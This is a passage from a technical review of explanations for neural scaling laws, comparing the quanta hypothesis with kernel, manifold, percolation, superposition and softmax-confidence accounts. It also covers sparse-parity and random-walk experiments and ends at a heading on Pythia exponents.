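Whether a drop looks sudden depends partly on how it is plotted. A loss that decays as $e^{-p_k t}$ completes 10% of its drop at $p_k t = 0.105$ and 90% at $p_k t = 2.30$, so the transition spans a factor of 22 in time. On a linear axis, the loss declines gradually, with its steepest slope at the start and no plateau.

The same decline looks more abrupt on a logarithmic time axis. For example, if a component affects one token in 10,000 and time is measured so that $p_k t = 1$ at step 10,000, its loss reaches 10% of its total drop at about step 1,050 and 90% at about step 23,000. On a graph running from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the curve is nearly flat for the first half, makes most of its drop across about a fifth of the width, and is then nearly flat again. Many readers would call that a sudden improvement after a long wait. The choice of axis can therefore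 create apparent suddenness, much as critics say the choice of scoring rule does for emergent abilities.

On a logarithmic time axis, every component's curve has the same shape, differing only in position. On a linear axis, the time from 10% to 90% is $2.2/p_k$, so rarer components take longer. A width in training steps therefore means little without knowing when the drop happened. A drop that lasts 10,000 steps is sharp if it begins at step 1,000,000 but very gradual if it begins at step 100.

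A drop much narrower than a factor of 22 can't come from exponential decay at a constant rate. The growth equation that Ziyin and colleagues derived gave a factor of 1.6 or 1.24, depending on the starting weights. Induction heads form while the amount of training data roughly doubles, so at least one mechanism in real language models appears far more abruptly than such a decay would allow. But the width of a drop can't by itself show whether the process is discrete or continuous, since Ziyin's equation is smooth and gives a narrow transition, while Hutter's learner is discrete and gives a factor of 22 after averaging over training sets.

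The two accounts differ more clearly in how many components are partly learned at any one time. With exponential decay and α = 0.5, when the 1,000th component has completed 90% of its drop, the 7,800th has already completed 10%, so thousands of components are improving together. With sharp steps, the network would be learning one or a few at a time. The mean loss is the same in both cases, so you have to look at the losses on individual tokens or skills to tell them apart.

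### Kernel modes: an order of learning without steps

The best-developed mathematical theory of components that are learned gradually concerns kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. Extremely wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression if their internal features hardly change during training.

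Any function that a kernel method can learn is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenmodes, which are fixed patterns over the space of inputs. Each mode *k* has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and gradient descent learns modes with large eigenvalues faster. For squared error, the loss due to mode *k* falls as $e^{-2\lambda_k t}$. If the eigenvalues and the initial loss due to each mode both fall with rank as power laws, the total loss falls as a power law with the same exponent that Ziyin and colleagues obtained for features that appear in sharp steps.

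Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated how the eigenvalues affect the rate at which average error falls with the number of training examples. They compared this result with earlier findings that neural networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) traces nontrivial power laws in such models to power laws in the variation of the inputs and in the weights of the target function. So in kernel theory, as in the quanta hypothesis, a power law in the loss requires a power law in the data.

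With limited data, the transitions are even more gradual. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty κ to discourage large weights, is a simple comparison. It recovers a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ of a mode, so every mode is partly learned, and the squared error left is proportional to $[\kappa/(\lambda+\kappa)]^2$. Having fewer examples acts much like increasing κ. For the loss on a mode to go from 10% to 90% of its drop, κ must shrink 40-fold.

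A defender of the quanta hypothesis can reply that the kernel theory shares most of its claims. Kernel modes form a countable list, their importance can follow a power law, and regression learns them in order. Only discreteness is missing, and learning each mode over a factor of about 22 in time might look discrete on a logarithmic axis. This reply seems largely right about the mean loss, since the kernel theory is close to a version of the quanta hypothesis in which each skill is learned gradually.

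The accounts still differ on individual predictions. A typical mode extends over much of the input space, like a sine wave, which is nonzero almost everywhere. Each prediction therefore depends on many modes and improves in many small steps, so nearly every token would be polygenic. The kernel and the data also fix the modes before training, whereas quanta are modules that the network builds. Nothing in a fixed kernel corresponds to the formation of an induction head and its partner. The kernel theory is exact for kernels, but its relevance to language models depends on how much their features change in training, and networks that form induction heads evidently do change them.

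### Approximating a smooth function

The manifold account treats a network as approximating a smooth function, rather than learning a list of skills, and a larger network as approximating it more finely. Each input may consist of thousands of numbers, but the features that matter for the task are assumed to vary in far fewer independent ways. These features form a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, whose number of dimensions, *d*, is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

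Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived a scaling law by cutting such a space into small cubes. If each cube has sides of length *s*, the number of cubes is proportional to $s^{-d}$, and so is the number of parameters *N* needed to describe the function in all of them. A network with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can fit a straight-line approximation in each cube. For a smooth function, the error of that approximation is proportional to $s^2$ and the squared error to $s^4$. Hence

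$$L - L_\infty \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because the excess loss from a small error in the probabilities is proportional to the square of that error. In 12 dimensions the exponent is 1/3, so halving the side length of the cubes takes 4,096 times as many parameters and reduces the loss 16-fold.

In this picture, the loss depends on the size of the pieces, whereas in the quanta hypothesis it depends on how many pieces the network has learned. A small model captures everything a large one does, but more coarsely. If the loss on a single prediction follows the power law with an exponent of 1/3, parameters must increase 729-fold for that loss to fall from 90% of its starting value to 10%, which is too gradual to look like a step even on a logarithmic axis.

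The theory predicts that the intrinsic dimension should equal 4 divided by the scaling exponent, which can be checked without measuring any frequencies. Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension from distances between the internal activations that different inputs produce. In a space of many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest one, so the dimension can be estimated from the ratio of the two distances. When they trained networks to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 input features, the measured dimension was almost exactly 4 divided by the exponent. When the task was a sum of independent parts, each with its own manifold, the part with the most dimensions set the exponent, as the theory predicts.

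The theory fit language much less well. The parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension of GPT-type models was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that the theory gives only a lower bound on the exponent, since a function with special structure is easier to approximate. The measurement might also overstate the dimension if the network superimposes several manifolds in one layer. Both explanations are possible, but they make the theory difficult to refute with language data. The mismatch also grows if the fit includes a loss floor, which Kaplan's original fit didn't. A later reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla models found an exponent of about 0.35, which would imply a dimension of only 11 or 12.

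Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, connected the manifold and kernel accounts by showing that, for very wide networks, the exponent from resolving a smooth manifold also follows from the eigenvalues of certain kernels. They distinguished this scaling from a second kind, in which the model or dataset is already so large that the loss approaches the value it would have at infinite size. They found that merging the labels of an image task into broader classes left the exponents unchanged, while changing the images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponents. This fits the idea that the geometry of the inputs sets the exponent. It is weaker evidence against quanta, since broader classes could need different skills whose frequencies fall off at the same rate.

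### Separate skills that a network learns gradually

Ari Brill's percolation model, in *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, contains both the manifold account and the quanta hypothesis as regimes and shows what determines which one applies. It represents possible inputs as points on a grid and links each pair of neighbouring points at random, with probability *p*. A link means that the same rule gives the right answer for both points. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster is a separate subtask with its own function to learn.

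Above a critical value of *p*, one cluster spans the whole grid and dominates the data, so there is essentially one function to approximate, as in the manifold account. At the critical value, there are clusters of all sizes. If the grid has six or more dimensions, the size of the *k*-th largest is proportional to $k^{-2}$, which corresponds to α = 1. Below the critical value, the power law holds up to some maximum cluster size. Brill identifies these clusters with quanta.

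A network learns each of Brill's clusters gradually, however. Each cluster is a four-dimensional object with a continuous function on it, and the loss on that function falls as a power law, with exponent β, in the resources that the network devotes to it. The exponent is 1 for networks with rectified linear units, by the same 4/*d* rule as before, and 0.5 for a cruder method that assigns one constant value to each region. If β is much larger than α, the network models each cluster so quickly that the total loss depends on how many clusters it has reached, and falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If β is much smaller than α, most of the remaining loss comes from imperfect approximation within the largest clusters, and the total loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. For data, β is compared with α/(α+1) instead. In the general derivation, too, a long tail in each component's loss can dominate the total.

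For networks with rectified linear units at the critical point, β and α are both 1, so scaling with model size is on the boundary between the two regimes. Scaling with data is in the quanta regime, with an exponent of 1/2. A task can therefore consist of distinct skills with power-law frequencies even if no skill is learned suddenly.

Brill's experiments tested only part of this. He simulated sets of 316 clusters and fitted them with a form of nearest-neighbour regression. The results agreed well with the predictions across 50 random seeds. However, this method has β = 0.5, which puts model scaling in the regime of smooth approximation and data scaling on the boundary. The regression was also given the identity of each point's cluster, so it did not have to learn which skill an input required. Brill left tests with neural networks to future work.

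Brill suggests that language may be at or below the critical point because language models handle so many unrelated tasks, which is plausible but still a conjecture. His predicted data exponent of 0.5 is higher than the 0.28 to 0.37 estimated from Chinchilla, and he takes the gap to mean that more efficient learning is possible. Since his theory describes an ideal learner, an exponent below the prediction can't refute it.

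### Features that share dimensions

In the explanations so far, a larger network either learns more components or approximates a function more finely. It could also store the same components with less noise. Each layer of a network represents its input as a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is the layer's width. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, the layer could hold only *m* features. Language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and widths of at most a few thousand, so some of the directions must overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Reading out one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active, an error called interference.

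The interference between two features depends on how much their directions overlap. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 along *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/*m*. The mean squared overlap between two random feature directions in a model of width *m* is therefore 1/*m*. If the loss is proportional to the squared interference, doubling the width halves the loss.

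In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in small networks that compress many features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or with its opposite. With weak superposition, the networks represented the most common features cleanly and ignored the rest, and the loss was close to the total frequency of the ignored features. When feature frequencies were proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss fell as $m^{-\alpha}$, as in the quanta hypothesis.

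With strong superposition, the networks represented all the features, and the loss fell approximately as 1/*m* whether feature frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or linearly. Only a steep power law, with α above about 0.5, changed the exponent, to roughly 2α. The geometry produced the power law in the loss even when the feature frequencies didn't follow one.

The noise in each feature changes gradually here. A loss proportional to 1/*m* falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value over a ninefold range of widths, and common and rare features improve together. This contradicts the quanta hypothesis's claim that extra parameters provide room for skills that a smaller network lacks. It doesn't contradict sudden learning during training, because a network could acquire its features one by one and still store them in overlapping directions.

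To compare the theory with language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated tokens as features and examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between the output directions of different tokens fell roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the Chinchilla fit. Both are close to 1, though about two standard errors below it. Token frequencies in these data had α near zero, where weak superposition would predict that the loss barely improves with width.

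The agreement is impressive for such a simple theory. But random directions already have overlaps of 1/*m*, so finding this pattern in real models doesn't show that interference causes most of their loss. Tokens are also only a stand-in for whatever features a model uses internally. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and his co-authors acknowledge that the layers between input and output contribute their own loss. They expect this loss to fall at a similar rate but don't derive that rate.

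Superposition can also affect the order of learning. When Chen and colleagues forced their 1,024 features into a narrower layer, the network no longer learned common features first. The random mixing gave all the features similar learning rates, and their losses fell together. In the middle of training, the total loss declined roughly as 1/*t* regardless of the feature frequencies. For one set of frequencies, the exponent was about 0.09 without superposition and about 1 with it, a more than tenfold increase.

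This result challenges even the kernel picture, in which learning still follows an order but has no sudden steps. So far, though, it holds only for a toy model with a fixed random compression. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the exponent is 1, and found it only when the output included a bias and a rectified linear unit. The loss of language models also falls much more slowly than 1/*t*. If superposition does contribute a 1/*t* term, some slower process must account for most of the loss late in training.

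### Growing confidence and the one-third law

The slower process may come from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must raise that token's logit far above the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this alone can produce a power law, whatever the frequencies in the data.

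The argument is easiest to follow for a model that already ranks the candidates correctly on every input. All that remains is to multiply its logits by a growing factor *B*. The loss on an input is then tiny unless its two best candidates are nearly tied, with an original gap of less than about 1/*B*. If the data include near-ties of every size, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/*B*, and so is the mean loss. Gradient descent increases *B* at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss:

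$$L \propto \frac{1}{B}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} \propto -\frac{dL}{dB} \propto \frac{1}{B^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \propto t^{1/3}, \quad L \propto t^{-1/3}$$

Here *L* is the reducible loss, and *t* is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. The law applies while *B* is large but far below the value that would match the true distribution. Training slows because the remaining errors come from a shrinking share of inputs, which supply a weaker and weaker signal.

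The model has the right answers from the beginning and only becomes more confident in them, so no skill appears in this process. An input's loss still begins to fall later if its candidates are closer together, so the order of learning depends on how ambiguous the inputs are rather than how common they are. Each input's loss also falls very gradually. With two candidates, *B* must increase 18-fold for the loss on one input to go from 10% to 90% of its drop. If *B* grows as the cube root of time throughout, training time must increase by a factor of about 6,000.

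In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) solved a version in which the model also has to find the right answers and random batches of examples add noise. The share of wrong answers fell as $t^{-1/3}$ too. Lowering the learning rate during training made this share fall faster, with the exponent moving towards 1/2, but made the loss fall more slowly. The result requires inputs with a definite correct label, and they note that noisy labels can hide it. They present the mechanism as complementary to explanations based on the data.

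The evidence from language models is suggestive. Liu, Liu and their co-authors evaluated saved checkpoints of the Pythia models and fitted the loss in the later part of training with a power law plus a constant. The exponents were very close to 1/3, and models of different sizes fell on the same curve once the constant was subtracted. OLMo models behaved similarly. Contrary to the simplest version of the theory, the output logits grew at about the predicted rate for a while and then stopped, while the loss continued to fall. They suggested that the loss kept falling because the weights were still changing direction.

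Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, give a different explanation, based on attention. Attention heads also use softmax, to decide how much to take from each earlier position, and some have to concentrate on very few positions. The theory shows that a softmax with a sharply peaked target can slow training in the same way anywhere in the network. In Pythia, the logits of some attention heads kept growing approximately as $t^{1/3}$ late in training. The team then trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to match another model's logits directly, bypassing the output softmax. Attention logits still grew at about the predicted rate, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3. So the output softmax can't be the only cause, and attention is the more likely bottleneck.

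The quanta hypothesis also gives an exponent of 1/3 for training steps and data if α = 0.5, so an exponent of 1/3 does not by itself count against it. But in the quanta hypothesis the exponent depends on the skill frequencies, so a dataset with different frequencies should have a different exponent. The softmax theory predicts 1/3 for any sufficiently varied data with peaked distributions. In small-scale experiments, adding power-law structure to the data left the exponent at 1/3.

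Both processes could also operate in one network. An attention head might form abruptly, as induction heads do, and then keep becoming slightly more selective for the rest of training. The reducible loss would contain one term from missing skills, proportional to $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, and another from incomplete concentration in skills the network had already learned, proportional to $t^{-1/3}$. The term that decays more slowly would dominate late in training. This would be the missing-skills term if α were below 0.5 and the incomplete-concentration term if α were above 0.5.

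## Experiments on artificial tasks whose skills are known

Nobody has a complete list of the skills that predicting text requires, so it is hard to check whether a language model learns them one at a time. In an artificial task, the experimenter chooses the skills and how often each is needed, and can then track the loss on each skill separately. Such a task can test whether an ordinary network behaves as the quanta hypothesis predicts when the data satisfy its assumptions, but not whether language satisfies them.

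### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In a sparse parity problem, only a few positions in the string count, and the network has to learn which ones from examples. Michaud and his co-authors combined many such problems into one task, multitask sparse parity. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is 1 to indicate the subtask. The remaining bits are task bits, and each subtask has its own set of positions that count.

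In a small version with three subtasks and eight task bits, an input might be 010 11001010. The second control bit is on, so subtask 2 applies. If subtask 2 depends on the task bits at positions 2 and 7, which are both 1, their sum is even and the answer is 0. Changing the bit at position 7 would change the answer to 1, while changing any of the six irrelevant task bits would have no effect. If the first control bit were on instead, and subtask 1 used positions 1 and 4, the same task bits would give the answer 1.

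Partial knowledge of a parity task does not lower the loss. The task bits are random, so if a network has found only one of the two relevant positions, both answers are still equally likely. Its loss is 1 bit (0.69 nats), the same as if it had found neither. With three relevant positions among 100, there are 161,700 possible triples, and only the right one helps. Each subtask is therefore about as close as possible to an ideal quantum, and every input is monogenic by construction.

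The main experiment had 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three relevant positions per subtask. With α = 0.4, the frequency of the *k*-th subtask was proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so the most common one made up about 35% of examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 rectified linear units. Training used the Adam optimiser, a widely used rule for turning gradients into parameter updates, and batches of 20,000 examples. A typical batch contained about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and one of the rarest.

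Michaud's team trained networks on fresh examples at every step, for up to 200,000 steps, when studying the effects of model size and training time. When studying the effect of the amount of data, they passed repeatedly over fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded each network's lowest test loss.

The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau, then dropped steeply and levelled off near zero. The drops came at different times, and the mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The results were similar for the amount of data and the number of parameters. Networks failed at a given subtask below a rough threshold and solved it above that threshold. They learned the subtasks approximately in order of frequency. The curves for model size were noisier, possibly because the starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. The data runs all used the same seed and network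 size, which would have removed that source of scatter.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) later found the same pattern in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, where they trained a network on 64 two-bit parities. The drop in the mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When tasks shared components, prerequisites changed the order of learning, and the loss on a task that needed two parities could fall in two separate steps. Wang, Yang and their colleagues used modular arithmetic instead of parity for a similar purpose.

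*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) trained networks with widths from 8 to 128 on tasks with four different frequency distributions, and the tasks again appeared in order of usefulness as width grew. But when the frequencies fell off steeply, the wider networks used part of their extra width to represent the most common tasks more fully rather than to represent rarer ones. This departs from the assumption that every quantum takes a fixed number of parameters and that extra capacity always goes to the next most useful quantum.

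### Exponents that miss the predictions

With α = 0.4, the theory predicts exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and training steps. The measured exponent for steps was about 0.45. Michaud and his co-authors traced the difference to the learning times. They counted a subtask as learned once its loss was below 0.1 bits, and found that learning time was proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$, where the theory assumes $p_k^{-1}$. A subtask ten times rarer therefore took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the predicted ten times.

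That correction explains less than half of the gap. If learning time is proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ and frequency to $k^{-1.4}$, the network learns the *n*-th subtask at a time proportional to $n^{1.13}$. After *S* steps, it has learned a number of subtasks proportional to $S^{0.88}$, and the loss falls as $S^{-0.35}$.

The rest may come from the length of the list. The derivation of the power law assumes infinitely many quanta, but this task had only 500. With *M* subtasks in total, the loss after learning *n* of them is proportional to $n^{-\alpha} - M^{-\alpha}$, and on logarithmic axes it falls with a slope of

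$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(n/M)^{\alpha}}$$

For *M* = 500 and α = 0.4, the slope is already 0.51 when the network has learned 11 subtasks, and it reaches 0.84 after 100. Given the measured learning times, a slope of 0.51 against subtasks learned corresponds to 0.45 against training steps. This effect is large enough to matter, but how much it contributed depends on the range over which the line was fitted.

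When Michaud's team also varied α, the curves still looked like power laws, but the exponents matched the theory only roughly. The parameter exponent was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. The finite number of subtasks can't explain the shortfall at small α, because a finite list makes the curves steeper. The team suggested that a network's size affects both how much it can hold and how well it trains.

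For small α, the data exponent was well above $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The number of subtasks that the networks eventually learned grew approximately as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, as predicted. But the scaling curve used the minimum mean test loss, which occurred before the networks had learned all of those subtasks. The rule for how many skills a dataset supports therefore matched the results better than the exponent that the theory derives from it.

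### The Domino effect

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a team that included Michaud, offers a reason why rare subtasks are learned sooner than expected. The team trained a two-layer network with Adam on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, although its gradient was ten times weaker, which would suggest ten times as long. The network made little progress on the rare task until it had finished the common one, and then learned it quickly. The team named this the Domino effect.

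The cause lies in the optimiser. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a task with a tenth of the gradient progresses at a tenth of the speed from the start. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the step size depends much less on the gradient's size. Sign gradient descent is the extreme version, in which every parameter moves by the same fixed amount at each step and only the direction depends on the gradient.

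Suppose the common task pushes a parameter up with a strength of 1 and the rare task pushes it down with a strength of 0.1. The sum is 0.9, so the parameter goes up by a full step. It would also go up by a full step if the rare task pushed up or were absent, so the rare task has no influence. Once the network has solved the common task, that task's gradient disappears. The sum is then −0.1, and the parameter goes down by a full step. The network now learns the rare task as fast as it learned the common one, so it solves both tasks in twice the time it took to solve the common one.

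Liu et al. checked this reasoning in a toy model with 1,000 parameters and two tasks, where progress on each task meant moving the parameters in one direction, and the two directions were at right angles. Under plain gradient descent, the rarer task's learning time was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Under sign gradient descent, the ratio of the two learning times levelled off at 2 as the rarer task's frequency fell. Adam's results were in between.

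If many skills queue up in this way and each takes a time $t_0$, the network has learned $n = S/t_0$ of them after *S* steps. The reducible loss is still proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so

$$L - L_\infty \propto S^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha_S = \alpha = \alpha_N$$

The quanta hypothesis had $\alpha_S = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$ only because it assumed that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency.

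A strict queue requires each skill to be much more common than the next, and power-law frequencies don't satisfy this. With α = 0.4, the 100th subtask is only 1.4% more common than the 101st. In the toy model, too, clear dominoes appeared only for the first few skills and for steep frequency distributions. But the exponent doesn't depend on a queue. Liu and colleagues also proposed a simpler model in which skills compete for shares of each update. If $u_k$ is the part of skill *k* that the network has yet to learn, then

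$$\frac{du_k}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where η sets the speed and $N_0$ represents the part of the update that goes to waste, for example on noise. With no waste, adding up this equation over all skills makes the fraction cancel:

$$\sum_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = -\eta$$

The total amount of skill therefore grows at a constant rate, regardless of the skills' frequencies. With power-law frequencies, the boundary between learned and unlearned skills moves along the list in proportion to time, so the loss falls as $t^{-\alpha}$.

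In this model, each skill improves gradually, and many neighbouring skills improve at the same time. With α = 0.4, the unlearned part of a rare skill falls from 90% to 10% as training time increases about ninefold. An exponent of $\alpha_S = \alpha$ is therefore not evidence that learning is sudden, and neither was $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

The waste term also shows how an exponent could fall between these two values. As the network learns, the sum in the denominator shrinks until $N_0$ is the larger term. The denominator is then nearly constant, so every skill improves at a rate proportional to its frequency, and the exponent returns to $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. In the toy model, noisier gradients, smaller batches and higher learning rates all increased $N_0$.

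Liu and his co-authors then returned to the task with 500 subtasks and trained networks of 300 hidden units with four settings of Adam, including one equivalent to sign gradient descent. The exponents changed with the setting. For the settings that trained best, $\alpha_S$ mostly fell between $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $\alpha$, and neither formula was exact. The parameter exponent tended to fall in the same range, although both theories set it equal to $\alpha$. One setting gave consistently lower parameter exponents than the default, and a theory in which parameters only provide room for skills cannot explain such a difference between optimizer settings.

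The Domino effect is thus a good explanation for part of the misfit, but it can't explain all of it, because the original exponent of 0.45 is higher even than the Domino value of 0.4. The finite list of subtasks would raise the exponent. Results with plain gradient descent fit the original rule better. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified version of the parity task and recovered the exponents of the quanta hypothesis. After calibration on one skill, their model predicted when a two-layer network would learn the next four.

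This weakens one of the theory's few quantitative tests. If the data and parameter exponents of a language model trained with Adam do not satisfy $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, the optimiser may be the reason.

### Progress that the loss does not show

The network appears to learn nothing during the plateau before each drop. It might be searching blindly, changing its weights at random until it finds the right set of positions. If so, its chance of success in the next thousand steps would not depend on how long it had already trained.

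Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found evidence against this when they studied single sparse parity problems. They saw the usual plateau followed by a sudden drop, but throughout the plateau, training steadily strengthened the weights on the relevant bits compared with those on the irrelevant ones. From the beginning, the gradient contains a weak signal about which bits matter, and its effect accumulates. Measures computed from the weights can reveal this progress long before the loss or the error rate visibly changes.

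The growth equation of Ziyin and colleagues illustrates why the loss is a poor measure of a feature's early growth. If a feature's strength grows exponentially from one ten-thousandth of its final value, then by the time it reaches one hundredth, it has completed half of its growth on a logarithmic scale and about half of the waiting time has passed. But the squared-error loss, which is proportional to $(1-z)^2$ for a feature at a fraction *z* of its final strength, has fallen by only 2%, which would hardly be visible in the loss curve of a noisy training run.

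Hidden progress during the plateau makes it harder to say what "discrete" means in the quanta hypothesis. The assumption that a network has either learned a quantum or not is wrong about the weights, even for the task that Michaud and his co-authors designed to illustrate it, since a network halfway along the plateau has different weights from an untrained one and will solve the problem sooner. But the assumption remains a good approximation for the loss, and the derivation of the power law uses only the loss, so the derivation still holds.

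The quanta hypothesis describes a network's progress partway through training entirely by the number of quanta it has learned. This description is incomplete for parity networks, because two networks with the same loss on every subtask can be at different distances from their next drop. In principle, a researcher with access to the weights could predict a drop that would surprise someone who had only the loss curves. This is easy for parity, where the relevant bits are known in advance, but in other cases it requires a guess about the mechanism.

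Critics of the hypothesis can also argue that the loss on a parity task is nearly all-or-nothing because partial knowledge doesn't reduce it. The same gradual change in the weights might produce a gradual decline in loss on a task where partial knowledge helps, as it does for many predictions in language. For example, a model that has learned only that the next word is a noun does better than one that hasn't. A defender could answer that learning to expect a noun is a separate, smaller quantum. That is possible, but then the theory needs a way of identifying quanta that doesn't rely on the shape of the loss curve.

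The final result is still discrete in one sense. A parity network either ends up with the right three positions or it doesn't, and no smooth sequence of partly useful solutions leads from one to the other. This discreteness is in which computations are useful, so a network can still build each of them gradually.

### Power laws without power-law data

In the parity experiments, the frequencies followed a power law, and so did the results. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested what happens when the frequencies don't follow one. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph, which is a set of points with links between some pairs. A walk starts at some point and repeatedly moves to a neighbour of the current point, each equally likely. Each point is a token, so predicting the next token requires knowing the current point's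 neighbours.

The graph was Erdős–Rényi, meaning that every pair of points had the same chance of being linked. It had 8,192 points and 53,292 links, so each point had 13 neighbours on average. All points were about equally common in the data. Moves were exactly equally common in the long run, because a point with more neighbours is visited more often, but those visits are split among more moves.

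If each of the 106,584 possible moves were a quantum, the quanta hypothesis would not predict a power law here. Every move would reach the threshold of τ examples at about the same amount of data, so the loss would drop abruptly. With Hutter's memorising learner, which needs only one example of each move, the loss would fall exponentially. If network size were the limit, the loss would fall linearly as parameters increased, until the network could hold all the moves.

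The loss instead fell as a power law plus a floor as parameters or data increased, with mean exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. To check that these were power laws, Barkeshli and his co-authors compared them with the best-fitting exponential curves. The exponential's squared error was about 7 times the power law's for parameters and 24 times for data. A smaller graph with 1,000 points and 5,000 links gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68.

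A power law in data can arise even if skills are learned gradually and occur equally often. For example, a learner could count how often each move occurs and use the observed proportions as its probabilities. After *D* tokens, the error in its estimates is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. The excess cross-entropy is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as 1/*D*. Every estimate gradually becomes more precise, so each component's loss has a long tail, and that tail determines the exponent of the total loss.

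The transformers improved more slowly than the counting learner, with an exponent of 0.75 that no one has derived. Barkeshli's team points out that power laws might develop in a network's internal activations even if the data contain none. They also suggest that larger models are easier to optimise and so reach a lower loss in the same number of steps.

The exact exponents may not be reliable. Each model was the best of a search over 14 learning rates with three seeds each, and the results for random graphs depended on careful searching. The fitted exponents also changed with the range of the fit. Barkeshli and his co-authors add that the power law in parameters might disappear with perfect optimisation at every size, since small models often fall short because of how they train rather than what they can represent. This caveat also applies to scaling laws for language.

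The result means that power-law use frequencies are sufficient for a power-law loss but not necessary, so the smooth curves of language models aren't evidence that the models' skills have power-law frequencies. Such evidence has to come from measuring the frequencies themselves. A defender of the quanta hypothesis can still say that the quanta of this task are shared components with unequal uses rather than individual moves. But nothing in the graph's structure suggests such components, so they would have to arise from the way the network represents the graph.

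The structure of the data affects the exponents. Barkeshli's team also trained two-layer transformers on text of increasing complexity. The simplest was bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real English. The next was text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and the most complex was real text.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
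|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Token frequencies in bigram text are highly unequal and roughly follow a power law, and this text gave the cleanest power-law fits of all. Its data exponent is clearly lower than that of the random walks, as expected if rare moves take longer to learn. But unequal frequencies alone didn't guarantee a cleaner fit. On a graph where links per point followed a power law, so that a few points had very many, the results resembled those for the Erdős–Rényi graph, and the fit for parameters was somewhat worse.

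The parameter exponent changed most, from 0.98 to 0.55, between bigram text and text from a one-layer transformer. Both imitate the same English text, so their frequencies of single tokens and pairs are presumably similar. The main difference is that each token in the transformer's text depends on more of the preceding context.

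## Measured scaling exponents compared with the predictions

The quanta hypothesis predicts that $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$, where $\alpha_N$ is the exponent for parameters and $\alpha_D$ is the exponent for data or training steps. Most measurements published so far don't fit this relation. Even a good fit wouldn't show that skills are discrete, because gradual learning leads to the same relation.

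### Two exponents for Pythia

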